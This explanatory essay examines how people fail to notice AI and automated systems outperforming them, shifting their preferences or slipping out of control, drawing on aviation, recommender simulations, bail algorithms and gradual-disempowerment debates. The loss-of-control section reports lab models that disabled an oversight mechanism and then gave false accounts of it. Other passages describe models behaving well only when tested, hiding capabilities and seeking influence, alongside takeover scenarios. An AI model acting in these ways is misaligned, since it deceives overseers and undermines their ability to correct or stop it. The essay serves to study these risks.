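# Why people may not notice when AI systems outperform them, steer them or escape their control

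## What it means to lose ground to a system without noticing

Automated systems select much of what people read, advise them on decisions and do a growing part of their work. People who use or supervise these systems may not notice that they have fallen behind them in skill, changed their minds under their influence or lost the means to correct them. *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports an interview with a Facebook user who had never seen a certain friend post anything and had concluded that the two of them were not close. The friend did post, but the software that picks stories for the feed had left hers out.

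A recommender system selects and orders what each user sees, usually to raise a measured quantity such as engagement, meaning how much people click, read and comment. A decision system takes the facts about a defendant, a loan applicant or a medical scan and returns a score or a recommendation. Chat assistants can do both jobs and also write text. Some of the most instructive failures come from autopilots and industrial plant controllers, which engineers have been investigating for much longer.

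### Outperformed, steered, unable to correct

A system outperforms a person when it does the same task better by a stated standard, and the performance gap is the difference between their results. Suppose a hospital has a diagnostic program read every scan overnight but files the results unopened. The program may find far more tumours than the radiologists do without anyone knowing. It would have influenced no one, and the hospital could still switch it off.

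People can also lose ground to a system because their own skills decline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites a clinical study of doctors who had worked with AI support for three months. Their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%, which is too small a change for a doctor to notice in a single day's work.

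Steering is a system's causal effect on what a person believes, wants or does, whether or not anyone intended it. In another study that Bengio and colleagues describe, people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted toward the ones the model suggested. Steering people this way does not require a chatbot to write better than they do, and these writers could have deleted any of its sentences.

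Losing the ability to correct a system can happen without either. An emergency stop button with a broken wire behind it is enough, for as long as nobody presses it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, tells of a real case that came close to disaster. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The aircraft would have swung to the right, but the autopilot compensated, until it reached the limit of what it could do. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. The autopilot had given the pilots no advice, and nothing suggests that it flew better than they could have. (On a wide reading it did steer them a little, since its smooth flying kept up their belief that nothing was wrong. But what they lost was the period in which a correction would still have been easy.)

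Outside such examples, the three tend to reinforce one another. A doctor who relies on a better system practises less and is then less able to catch its mistakes. It still helps to consider them separately when reading evidence. A survey might show that users know a chatbot writes better than they do, without showing whether they know it has changed their minds.

### What it takes to notice

To notice any of this, people need a baseline, a signal that differs from it, and someone who reads the signal correctly. They also need the power to act on what they notice, because a supervisor who sees a problem but can do nothing about it is no better a safeguard than one who sees nothing.

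*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme from management control theory to AI. A detector measures what is happening, an assessor compares it with a standard, an effector changes behaviour if the comparison shows a need, and a communications network carries information between them. Researchers have found failures at each of these steps.

Often the right baseline for comparison is what would have happened without the system, or with a different decision, but people rarely get to see it. Facebook's users saw the filtered feed, and Eslami and colleagues had to build a tool to show them the full list of friends' posts beside it. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns what that defendant would have done if released.

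When people can't know what would have happened otherwise, they rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about. A proxy can be wrong in ways that can't be detected from its own data. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that judges its routes by data from its timetable app and cuts the ones that look little used. Elderly passengers are badly under-represented in such data, so the company will go on thinking it made a sound decision even if they relied on the routes it cut.

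Even with a clear baseline, a system can cancel out the signs of a fault. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained how an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure. The controller works against each change in the variable it controls, so no trend appears until the process is beyond control. This happened on the 747 two years later. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

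Training can also make a chat assistant's mistakes harder to notice. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training moves the model towards the highly rated ones. Raters make mistakes, so a high rating doesn't guarantee a good answer. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, includes a study of a model that wrote summaries and learned from raters who were short of time. The summaries became more convincing but were more often false. Some contained made-up quotations that the raters took for real. A reader who judged these summaries by how they sounded would not be able to tell the good ones from the bad.

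Human feedback has substantially reduced some other faults, such as offensive output, which raters can recognize at a glance. But they usually can't recognize a fabricated quotation that quickly.

The Facebook user noticed her friend's silence but explained it wrongly. In other cases, people overlook evidence that is in plain view. Norman quotes a flight crew's report from 1987. A tank was leaking fuel, which was making the aircraft unbalanced, and the autopilot kept it level by turning the control wheel that the pilots also use. Neither pilot remarked on the wheel. After the second officer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge, the captain looked around and saw that the wheel was turned to the right.

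Two separate weaknesses can keep people from noticing that they are losing ground to a system. The first is limited attention. Bainbridge drew on experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which little happens. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The second weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. According to Bengio and colleagues, people may follow bad advice from a system because they miss the cues that point to an error, or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The system's judgement often will be better. Deferring to a system that is usually right is sensible most of the time, but it gives people little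 practice at spotting the exceptions.

**The power to act.** Another of Norman's cases involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had told the captain that the approach was too low, but the captain did not answer. The captain seldom answered such calls and often flew low, and the first officer did not realise that he was incapacitated, possibly already dead. The first officer had working controls within reach but strong social reasons not to take them, since the captain was also president of the airline and had just hired him. When United Airlines had captains feign a subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

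Norman used the case to argue that the problem is a lack of continual feedback, not automation itself. Without that feedback, people lose track of a process whether a machine or a colleague is running it.

Human oversight means that people watch a system and can correct or stop it. Bainbridge saw a problem with this that follows from the performance gap. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer decides faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should win when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible.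 She was writing about decisions that engineers could fully specify in advance, so the operator could at least consult a written rule afterwards, which the overseer of a modern AI model usually cannot do.

### What counts as losing control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways.

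Both editions distinguish active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the system's behavior undermines human control, for example by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Researchers have produced small versions of this in the laboratory, where models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, gave false accounts of what they had done.

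People can lose control passively, without any AI system resisting them. They may delegate important decisions to AI systems when those decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Or they could check the decisions but stop doing so, because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. Competition makes this more likely, because a company or government may delegate more than it otherwise would in order to keep up with a rival.

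Active loss of control is easier to notice than passive loss, because it involves some act that an alert person or a good monitor might catch. Passive loss may involve no such act, since each step can be a reasonable way to save effort, and people may still have the formal power to correct the system long after they have lost the knowledge to use it. Passive loss has been studied much less, as the 2025 edition acknowledges, and the 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys ways of framing the problem, allows for both instantaneous loss and loss that takes years. An example of the slow kind is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions, without any takeover.

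Chin and colleagues think this whole discussion has started in the wrong place, because writers on loss of control seldom define control. They define it in terms of people's goals, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. So the question is what humans can no longer do, whatever the AI can or cannot do.

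This means people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence have lost some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, though no AI system has taken charge of them. Control also comes in degrees, and any claim that it has been lost must specify who lost it and at what level. Systems far short of superintelligence can cause the loss, and Chin and colleagues hold that, on this definition, the potential for it has existed for a long time.

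The proposal is especially useful when a loss goes unnoticed, since it doesn't require anyone to establish what a system is aiming at. A hospital, for example, can test whether it could still diagnose its patients with the software off. But the proposal is so broad that a heater too weak for a blizzard also counts as a failure of control. A term that covers both heaters and machine takeover needs much more detail before a regulator can use it.

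The definition has more trouble with steering. Chin and colleagues count it as a failure when people swap good goals for ones that are unattainable or that threaten their own higher goals, as when someone is radicalised by online content and quits a job to join an extremist group. But if the influence changes a person's highest goals, that person may go on contentedly setting and achieving goals, and it is hard to see how this would count as a loss under the definition. For questions about oversight, it is easier to use the narrower sense, in which people have lost control of a system when they can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop it.

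On either definition, deliberately handing over a task is not a loss of control. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. A delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers and still gets its parcels delivered, because it sets the routes and incentives and can change them when a road closes. In a thought experiment, Norman imagines a captain who hands the aircraft to either the autopilot or the first officer. From the captain's seat, the flying is automatic either way. If an engine were slowly failing, the first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, whereas the autopilot of 1985 corrected without alerting the crew. A captain can safely give up the flying as long as news of trouble arrives early enough to take the controls back.

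## Theoretical arguments that a gap or a loss of control can stay hidden

### Errors that the checker misses

A person who checks a system's work learns only about the errors she catches, and their number depends on two things at once:

errors seen = real errors × catch rate

The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that a checker finds. If she finds 80 wrong answers in a batch of 1,000, she can't tell from that count alone whether the system made 100 errors and she missed a fifth of them, or it made 400 and she missed four-fifths.

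Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and she finds 80 of them. A year later her company uses a newer model that also gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and she finds only 30. The error rate she sees has fallen from 8% to 3%, while the number of errors she misses has risen from 20 to 70. If she still believes that she catches four errors in five, she will conclude that the new model made about 38 errors and that she missed seven or eight.

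More errors can go undetected even when the model really has improved. The number of undetected errors equals real errors × (1 − catch rate). Suppose a model makes 100 errors and 80% are caught, so 20 go undetected. If its successor makes half as many errors but only 30% are caught, it would look more than five times as good, because visible errors would fall from 80 to 15, yet undetected errors would rise from 20 to 35. At that catch rate, the successor would have to make fewer than 29 errors for the number of undetected errors to fall.

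The arithmetic doesn't require the catch rate to fall, but there are reasons to expect that it will. Developers find and remove obvious errors first, so the remaining ones are harder to see. RLHF adds to this because it rewards answers that look right to the rater. Telling the two factors apart requires measuring one of them separately, for instance by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real work. Adding a second checker may help less than hoped, because two people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

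Checking work is often much easier than producing it, though, and the catch rate can then stay high however good the system becomes. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The proof has a formal version for Lean, a program that verifies every step mechanically, so people can check the logic without being experts in the field. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture as mathematicians understand it, but that is far less work than following the proof.

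Few kinds of work come with such a checker. Software tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and legal opinions and business strategies don't have tests.

### What a score reveals

People can also discover a performance gap without understanding the work if someone keeps score. A spectator who doesn't know the rules of chess can still count the wins. The Elo chess rating system converts a win rate p into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points, so a player who wins 55% of the time is about 35 points ahead.

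A lead of that size is hard to see. Between two equal players, the share of wins in n games scatters around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so a short run of games can easily favour the weaker side. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, using the conventional two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the spectator needs

n ≈ ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

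games, assuming that every game ends in a win or a loss. (The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection.) Two opponents who play once a day would need more than two years. Larger gaps show up much sooner: a 60% win rate takes about 190 games and a 75% win rate about 30.

This works well against the problem of the limited checker when the gap is large and there are many trials. It works less well for a hospital that sees a dozen cases of a rare disease each year and learns the true diagnosis in only some of them. A score can also show only that the system does better, not whether it has changed anyone's mind or whether anyone could still correct it.

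For a score to reveal a gap, the standard behind it also has to stay fixed. Changes in chess players' preferences don't affect what counts as checkmate, but many AI systems are scored on their users' reactions, which the systems themselves can alter.

### A system that changes the standard

A recommender system that predicts clicks can raise its accuracy by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term in its title for changes of the second kind, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives. A news site that features inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, and those who remain may be easier to predict. Individual readers can also change, because seeing a fake story once makes it seem more accurate and may make them more likely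 to click on similar ones. Such shifts are sometimes welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. Hiding an incentive can protect people. For example, a recommender trained only on immediate results gets no feedback on how today's stories affect tomorrow's readers, so it cannot learn to manipulate them. But its engineers may not know that this protects users, and could remove the protection with a change that looks harmless.

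The researchers built very simple tests to find out when this happens. In one, a program has to guess two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round, so a bad guess now makes the next round easier. In another, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and loses a full point in the next. A program whose training counts only the current round should defect every time.

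Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. Many learners failed when the experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They gave up points in the current round to make later rounds easier, although nobody had changed what they were rewarded for. The outer loop of selection favoured learners whose earlier actions happened to have made their later rounds easier. Q-learning, another standard method, failed the dilemma test in three of five runs even without an outer loop. It tends to repeat its last move, so it often cooperates in the same rounds in which it benefits from having cooperated before, and it learns to associate cooperation with those better results.

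Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. At each step a user arrives, with more loyal types of user more likely to appear, and the recommender chooses a type of article for the top position. The user then clicks on something based on their interests. Afterwards, the user's interest in the topic of the top article always grows, and that type of user becomes more or less loyal depending on how much the article interested them.

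The users therefore change by construction, whatever the recommender does, so the experiment could only show whether the training method adds to the change. Population-based training did add to it. Accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests drifted further in total. Typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Only learners with an accuracy above 60% showed the extra drift, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit this route. An engineer who watched only accuracy would have seen an improvement, as in the case of the checker whose visible error rate fell.

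To fix this, the researchers rotated the learners among several copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models how far users' preferences, the standard by which they judge recommendations, can move. It represents a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ and each item as a vector x. The item's value to the user is the product uₜ · x, which is high when the two vectors point in the same direction. The recommender offers a selection, and the user picks from it at random, with odds that rise steeply with an item's value. The user then forms an expectation of what the site will offer in future and drifts towards tastes that this content would satisfy,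 while giving some weight to present tastes. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, and a recommender can get more engagement from them.

Next, they valued the same chosen items by three standards: the preferences that users held at the time, the preferences they had started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random selections. These are the totals that Carroll and colleagues report, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

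| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender, which was trained to maximise engagement over the whole run, ranked first when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its selections were worth about nothing by the preferences its users started with. If a company had asked these users at the end which recommender served them best, they would presumably have chosen the one that had changed them most. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by nearly 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but it is a lot for a company to give up over a harm that its usual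 measurements can't detect.

A real company cannot read its users' preferences directly, so the team tested whether a model that had seen only past selections and clicks could estimate shifts in them. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overrated the unpenalised one. Measured by users' initial preferences, the unpenalised recommender's true score was −0.08, but the model estimated 1.28.

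These users were all simulated, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

A deeper objection is that people's preferences change all the time, often for the better. If someone learns to love jazz after a year with a music service, the service would look bad by the standard of their initial preferences, although nothing has gone wrong. Both teams accept this. Krueger and colleagues don't want a recommender with an incentive to *preserve* preferences either, since it would resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Random selections aren't an obviously neutral baseline, but they at least take the choice away from the recommender. The objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that users' satisfaction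 cannot show whether a system has educated or manipulated them. Telling the difference requires outside evidence, such as a record of what the users wanted before or a comparison with similar people who didn't use the system.

### Proxies that improve while results get worse

A company could in principle run that comparison next week. Some writers describe a loss of control that takes years, with no step that anyone would identify as the moment it happened.

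In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) notes that someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't establish whether a vote for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because the answer comes too late and nobody knows how to measure it. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and what people care about.

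A police force might judge itself by the number of complaints and by how safe people say they feel. For a time, both figures would improve because the streets were safer. But hiding failures and suppressing complaints also improves the figures. If a sufficiently powerful process searches for whatever improves them, the figures can keep getting better while safety declines. Christiano gives similar examples of investors whose advisers end up convincing them that their money is having an effect on the world, and of laws that mainly create the appearance of addressing problems.

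He expects people to spot such failures and repair the proxies for a while. Eventually the repairs become too complex for human reasoning and must also be made by trial and error, again in pursuit of something measurable. There may never be a consensus that things have gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense it, but people would also really be getting richer for a while, and experts could disagree in good faith about whether the situation was good or bad.

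The essay's second half concerns AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and a test for pleasant behaviour would favour systems that appear pleasant. Small failures might still reveal these systems, but if people are good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into a larger response. Leaders might not discover that the institutions under them no longer obey until they issue an unusual order.

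*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether Christiano's story about proxies is likely enough to worry about, but does not claim that any of its objections is decisive. One objection is that institutions have long relied on bad proxies and have ways of catching them. If complaints to the police fall, a survey of crime victims can show whether crime has fallen too. For Christiano's story to work, the optimisation has to corrupt the survey as well, perhaps because people no longer realise that they are victims. That could happen, but it is a much stronger assumption than the failure of a single proxy.

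### The skill that monitoring needs

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that in the most likely risk scenarios, very few humans understand the most important domains. In 1983, Bainbridge had described how the operators of an automated plant can similarly end up not understanding the plant.

An experienced operator running a process by hand brings it smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice. Automation usually hands over control when something is wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy adjustment, so the loss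 of skill makes the fault harder to recognise as well as harder to fix.

Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people build it up by acting and finding out whether they were right. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment, and manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone monitoring an automated plant who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

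As long as the automation works, the plant's records may show none of this. Operators seldom have to step in when the automation is reliable, so their skill fades further and there are fewer chances for anyone to notice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that is not possible, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined.

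Better machines might make the lost skill unimportant. A plant whose automation fails ten times a year, with operators who prevent an accident 95% of the time, would have one accident every two years. If a newer system failed only once a year, but the operators were out of practice and prevented an accident only 60% of the time, the plant would have two accidents every five years. It would be slightly safer even though its operators had become much worse at their job. With only one failure a year, it could also take a long time to be sure that the operators had declined. Bainbridge's argument explains how a loss of skill can stay hidden, but not whether the loss outweighs the automation's benefits.

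Greater reliability alone has not made her concerns obsolete, however. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three domains where technology plays a critical role and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It is also unclear whether stricter procedures can replace skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the habit of treating variation in how people work as a liability, because few of the usual safety solutions would work without that variation. On that view, a company that trains its monitors to follow a checklist exactly may be removing some of the behaviour that would have caught an unexpected fault.

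### How feedback to the person in charge fails

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies a general framework from safety engineering to a person who oversees a system containing an AI. The overseer acts on beliefs about how the system works, called a process model, and uses feedback to correct them. If the feedback is wrong, missing or late, the beliefs go out of date and the overseer has no particular reason to doubt them. The same happens if a developer updates the AI without telling the overseer, or if the AI encounters situations unlike those in its training and nobody monitors for this.

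An overseer's beliefs about an AI system may also have been wrong from the beginning. Training may have produced a goal slightly different from the intended one, and the tests before release could not distinguish the two. Or the AI may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason. Either way, the test results would reassure the overseer. The overseer can also misjudge the system's abilities. If the system concealed them during testing, safeguards designed for a weaker system may be useless against it.

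Controls can then weaken for years without an accident. Following the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, the analysis describes organisations that grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong. They relax a rule, perhaps taking the lack of accidents as proof that they never needed it, and weaknesses build up until some event exposes several at once. An inquiry that fixes only what triggered the accident leaves the other weaknesses in place. Regular audits and a required review of the controls whenever the system changes can find weaknesses earlier.

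The absence of accidents is limited evidence of safety. If n independent trials pass without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below roughly 3/n. At that confidence level, a thousand days without an accident rule out a rate above about one in 330 days, but a rarer catastrophe remains possible. Those days are also much weaker evidence if the developer replaced the model last week.

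The analysis doesn't estimate how often these failures occur. It covers only the simple case in which people directly oversee a system already in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting AI agents, and it considers the managers and regulators above the overseer only where they fail to supply adequate safety rules.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human wants reasonably well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

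These reasons weaken if AI systems take over the work. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. A company that profits from replacing its workers can then spread the damage by spending the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the state instead supports everyone with taxes on AI, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. A partial precedent is the "rentier state", which lives largely on oil or similar revenue and can be less attentive to its citizens. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly to the point where they could not secure their own survival.

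Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice a loss of control and coordinate to stop it. Their direct answer is mostly about why coordinating would be difficult. They mainly argue that prosperity could keep people from noticing. Output grows, people may grow richer through investments or public payments, and elections continue, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. It is also hard to appreciate how human labour helps keep institutions responsive, because nobody has seen a society without it. Many of these institutions have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

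They do propose some substitutes, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. These measures rather weaken the case that the process would be invisible. If a statistical office can publish such figures every year, the public can follow the decline, and the argument has to be that people could not stop it.

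Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and economically productive in order to last, and that this constraint would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete. But he thinks the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis either depend on misaligned AI, meaning systems that don't do what people intend, or end with power concentrated among a few humans, and that neither would be a distinct way for humanity as a whole to lose control. He finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated, because people who lost their wages could still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them, much as fund managers do now.

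The critics' case is most directly relevant to noticing where it concerns people who already hold power. Shareholders, directors and ministers have strong selfish reasons to keep that power. Before agreeing to a new arrangement, each could ask their own AI advisers whether it would leave them powerless, and refuse if so, without coordinating with anyone else. They could lose power without realising it only if they had no trustworthy adviser or never asked.

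Defenders of the hypothesis answer that an organisation which waits for its leaders to understand every decision will lose to one that doesn't. They also doubt that leaders really direct the institutions they head. One of their examples is the British monarch. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government uses them. The example also supports the other side, because kings noticed when they were losing power, and Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war to keep his.

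Whether leaders would notice depends largely on the quality of the advice they get. A minister can't easily tell good advice from bad when the adviser knows far more, which is the problem of the limited checker again. If developers can make AI systems that reliably give honest advice, the critics have the stronger argument on this point. Otherwise, the hypothesis depends on misaligned AI, much as Davidson says.

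*Gradual Disempowerment* also doesn't fully develop the connection between its scenario and the more sudden danger of an AI takeover, as one co-author conceded in an online discussion of the paper. The co-author said the idea was interesting partly because gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely.

### When each argument holds

The argument from the limited checker applies when people judge work by inspecting it, have no separate estimate of the share of errors they catch, and face errors that become harder to see. It fails when a mechanical checker covers what matters, or when there are enough scored results to detect a gap of the size in question.

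A system can change the standard by which its users judge it only if their reactions shape what it does and it has enough contact with them to alter their tastes. The change stays hidden only if nobody recorded the users' earlier preferences and there is no comparable group without the system.

The failing proxies that Christiano describes go unrecognised if optimisation affects the cross-checks as well as the main measure. The operators that Bainbridge describes lose their skill unnoticed if the automation is so reliable that they rarely practise and nobody tests them. The loss of skill matters for safety only if the plant will still need them one day. Feedback failures persist where the overseer has only one channel of information and nobody audits whether it works.

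Gradual disempowerment requires AI systems to replace people in most of the roles that make institutions depend on people. It goes unnoticed only if the available measures and advisers also fail to reveal it. If they do reveal it but competition prevents anyone from acting, people will lose control knowingly.

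## Comparisons of people and decision systems against recorded outcomes

### Experts and formulas on the same cases

Psychologists have been comparing expert judgement with simple formulas since the mid-twentieth century. Typically, they use cases with known outcomes, such as former students who did or didn't finish their degrees. An expert predicts each outcome by thinking the case over, a formula predicts it by adding up a few facts with fixed weights, and the researchers check both predictions against the record. They call the expert's method clinical prediction, whether or not the expert is a clinician, and the formula's method statistical or mechanical prediction.

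In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published the first well-known tally of studies comparing clinicians with formulas. He counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chooses them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better (passage reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a much larger review by Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did so in 6% to 16%.

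In roughly half of the studies, experts and formulas did about equally well. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the mechanical method as almost invariably equal or superior, which is slightly too strong if experts clearly won in between 8 and 22 of the studies. An expert can win by knowing something that the formula leaves out, such as, in Meehl's example, that a man who goes to the cinema every week has just broken his leg. However, extra information didn't reliably help the experts. They did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person, perhaps because people are better at collecting information than at combining it.

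*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) quotes Daniel Kahneman's account of the "hostility and disbelief" with which clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas. They had years of practice, so it may seem odd that they hadn't already discovered how they compared with a formula.

They had little opportunity to find out from their work. A psychologist who advises a parole board may wait years to learn whether a prisoner reoffended, if she ever does. She probably didn't write her prediction down as a number, so she can't score it, and she never sees what a formula would have predicted for the same prisoner. Even with complete feedback, she would be slow to notice the gap. Suppose she is right in 60% of cases and the formula in 66%, and they disagree on three cases in ten. The formula is then right in 60% of the cases where they disagree. Detecting that advantage reliably takes about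 190 such cases, as it did for the chess players, so she would need more than 600 prisoners with known outcomes.

One apparent exception to Meehl's rule suggests how much feedback matters. Dressel and Farid gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. But the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which no judge does. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a replication that got nearly the same result under the same conditions, but people fell further behind the algorithms when they received no feedback.

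### When the decision determines what goes on record

Some decisions never produce feedback. An American judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. She can find out whether the people she released skip court, but not whether those she jailed would have. Researchers call it the selective labels problem when outcomes exist only for cases decided one way.

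The problem also makes it hard to test an algorithm that might replace or advise her. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the test data come from the same decisions that the new system should improve on. Suppose judges release young defendants only when a parent comes to court to vouch for them. The records will show that those released behave well, and an algorithm that has no data on the parents may rate all young defendants as safe to release.

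*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoids much of the problem of missing outcomes by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random and some judges are more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge might each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 fail to return. Because the outcomes of the lenient judge's 900 are all on record, the researchers can let an algorithm choose 100 more people to jail from among them without guessing at any missing outcomes. If 40 of those 100 had failed to return, 95 failures would remain among 800 releases, so the algorithm would match the strict judge's release rate with 17 fewer failures.

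Using data from New York City, the team concluded that judges were making large, avoidable errors. In one policy simulation, decisions based on the algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In New York, "crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The judges couldn't have seen this pattern while hearing cases, because each of them saw only a small share of these defendants and nobody had identified them as a group.

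The method assumes that cases are assigned to judges effectively at random and that the lenient judge is about as skilled as the strict one at choosing whom to jail first. The second assumption is needed because the algorithm picks additional people to jail from those the lenient judge released. The comparison can also only test stricter decisions. To estimate the effect of releasing people whom every judge would have jailed, the researchers had to infer how those people would behave from similar defendants who went free. That inference could be wrong if judges responded to something the data didn't record, such as a parent in the courtroom.

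Judges might also care about things that the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers the objection only for the aims they measured. If a judge released a defendant to keep a single parent out of jail, her decision would still count as an error.

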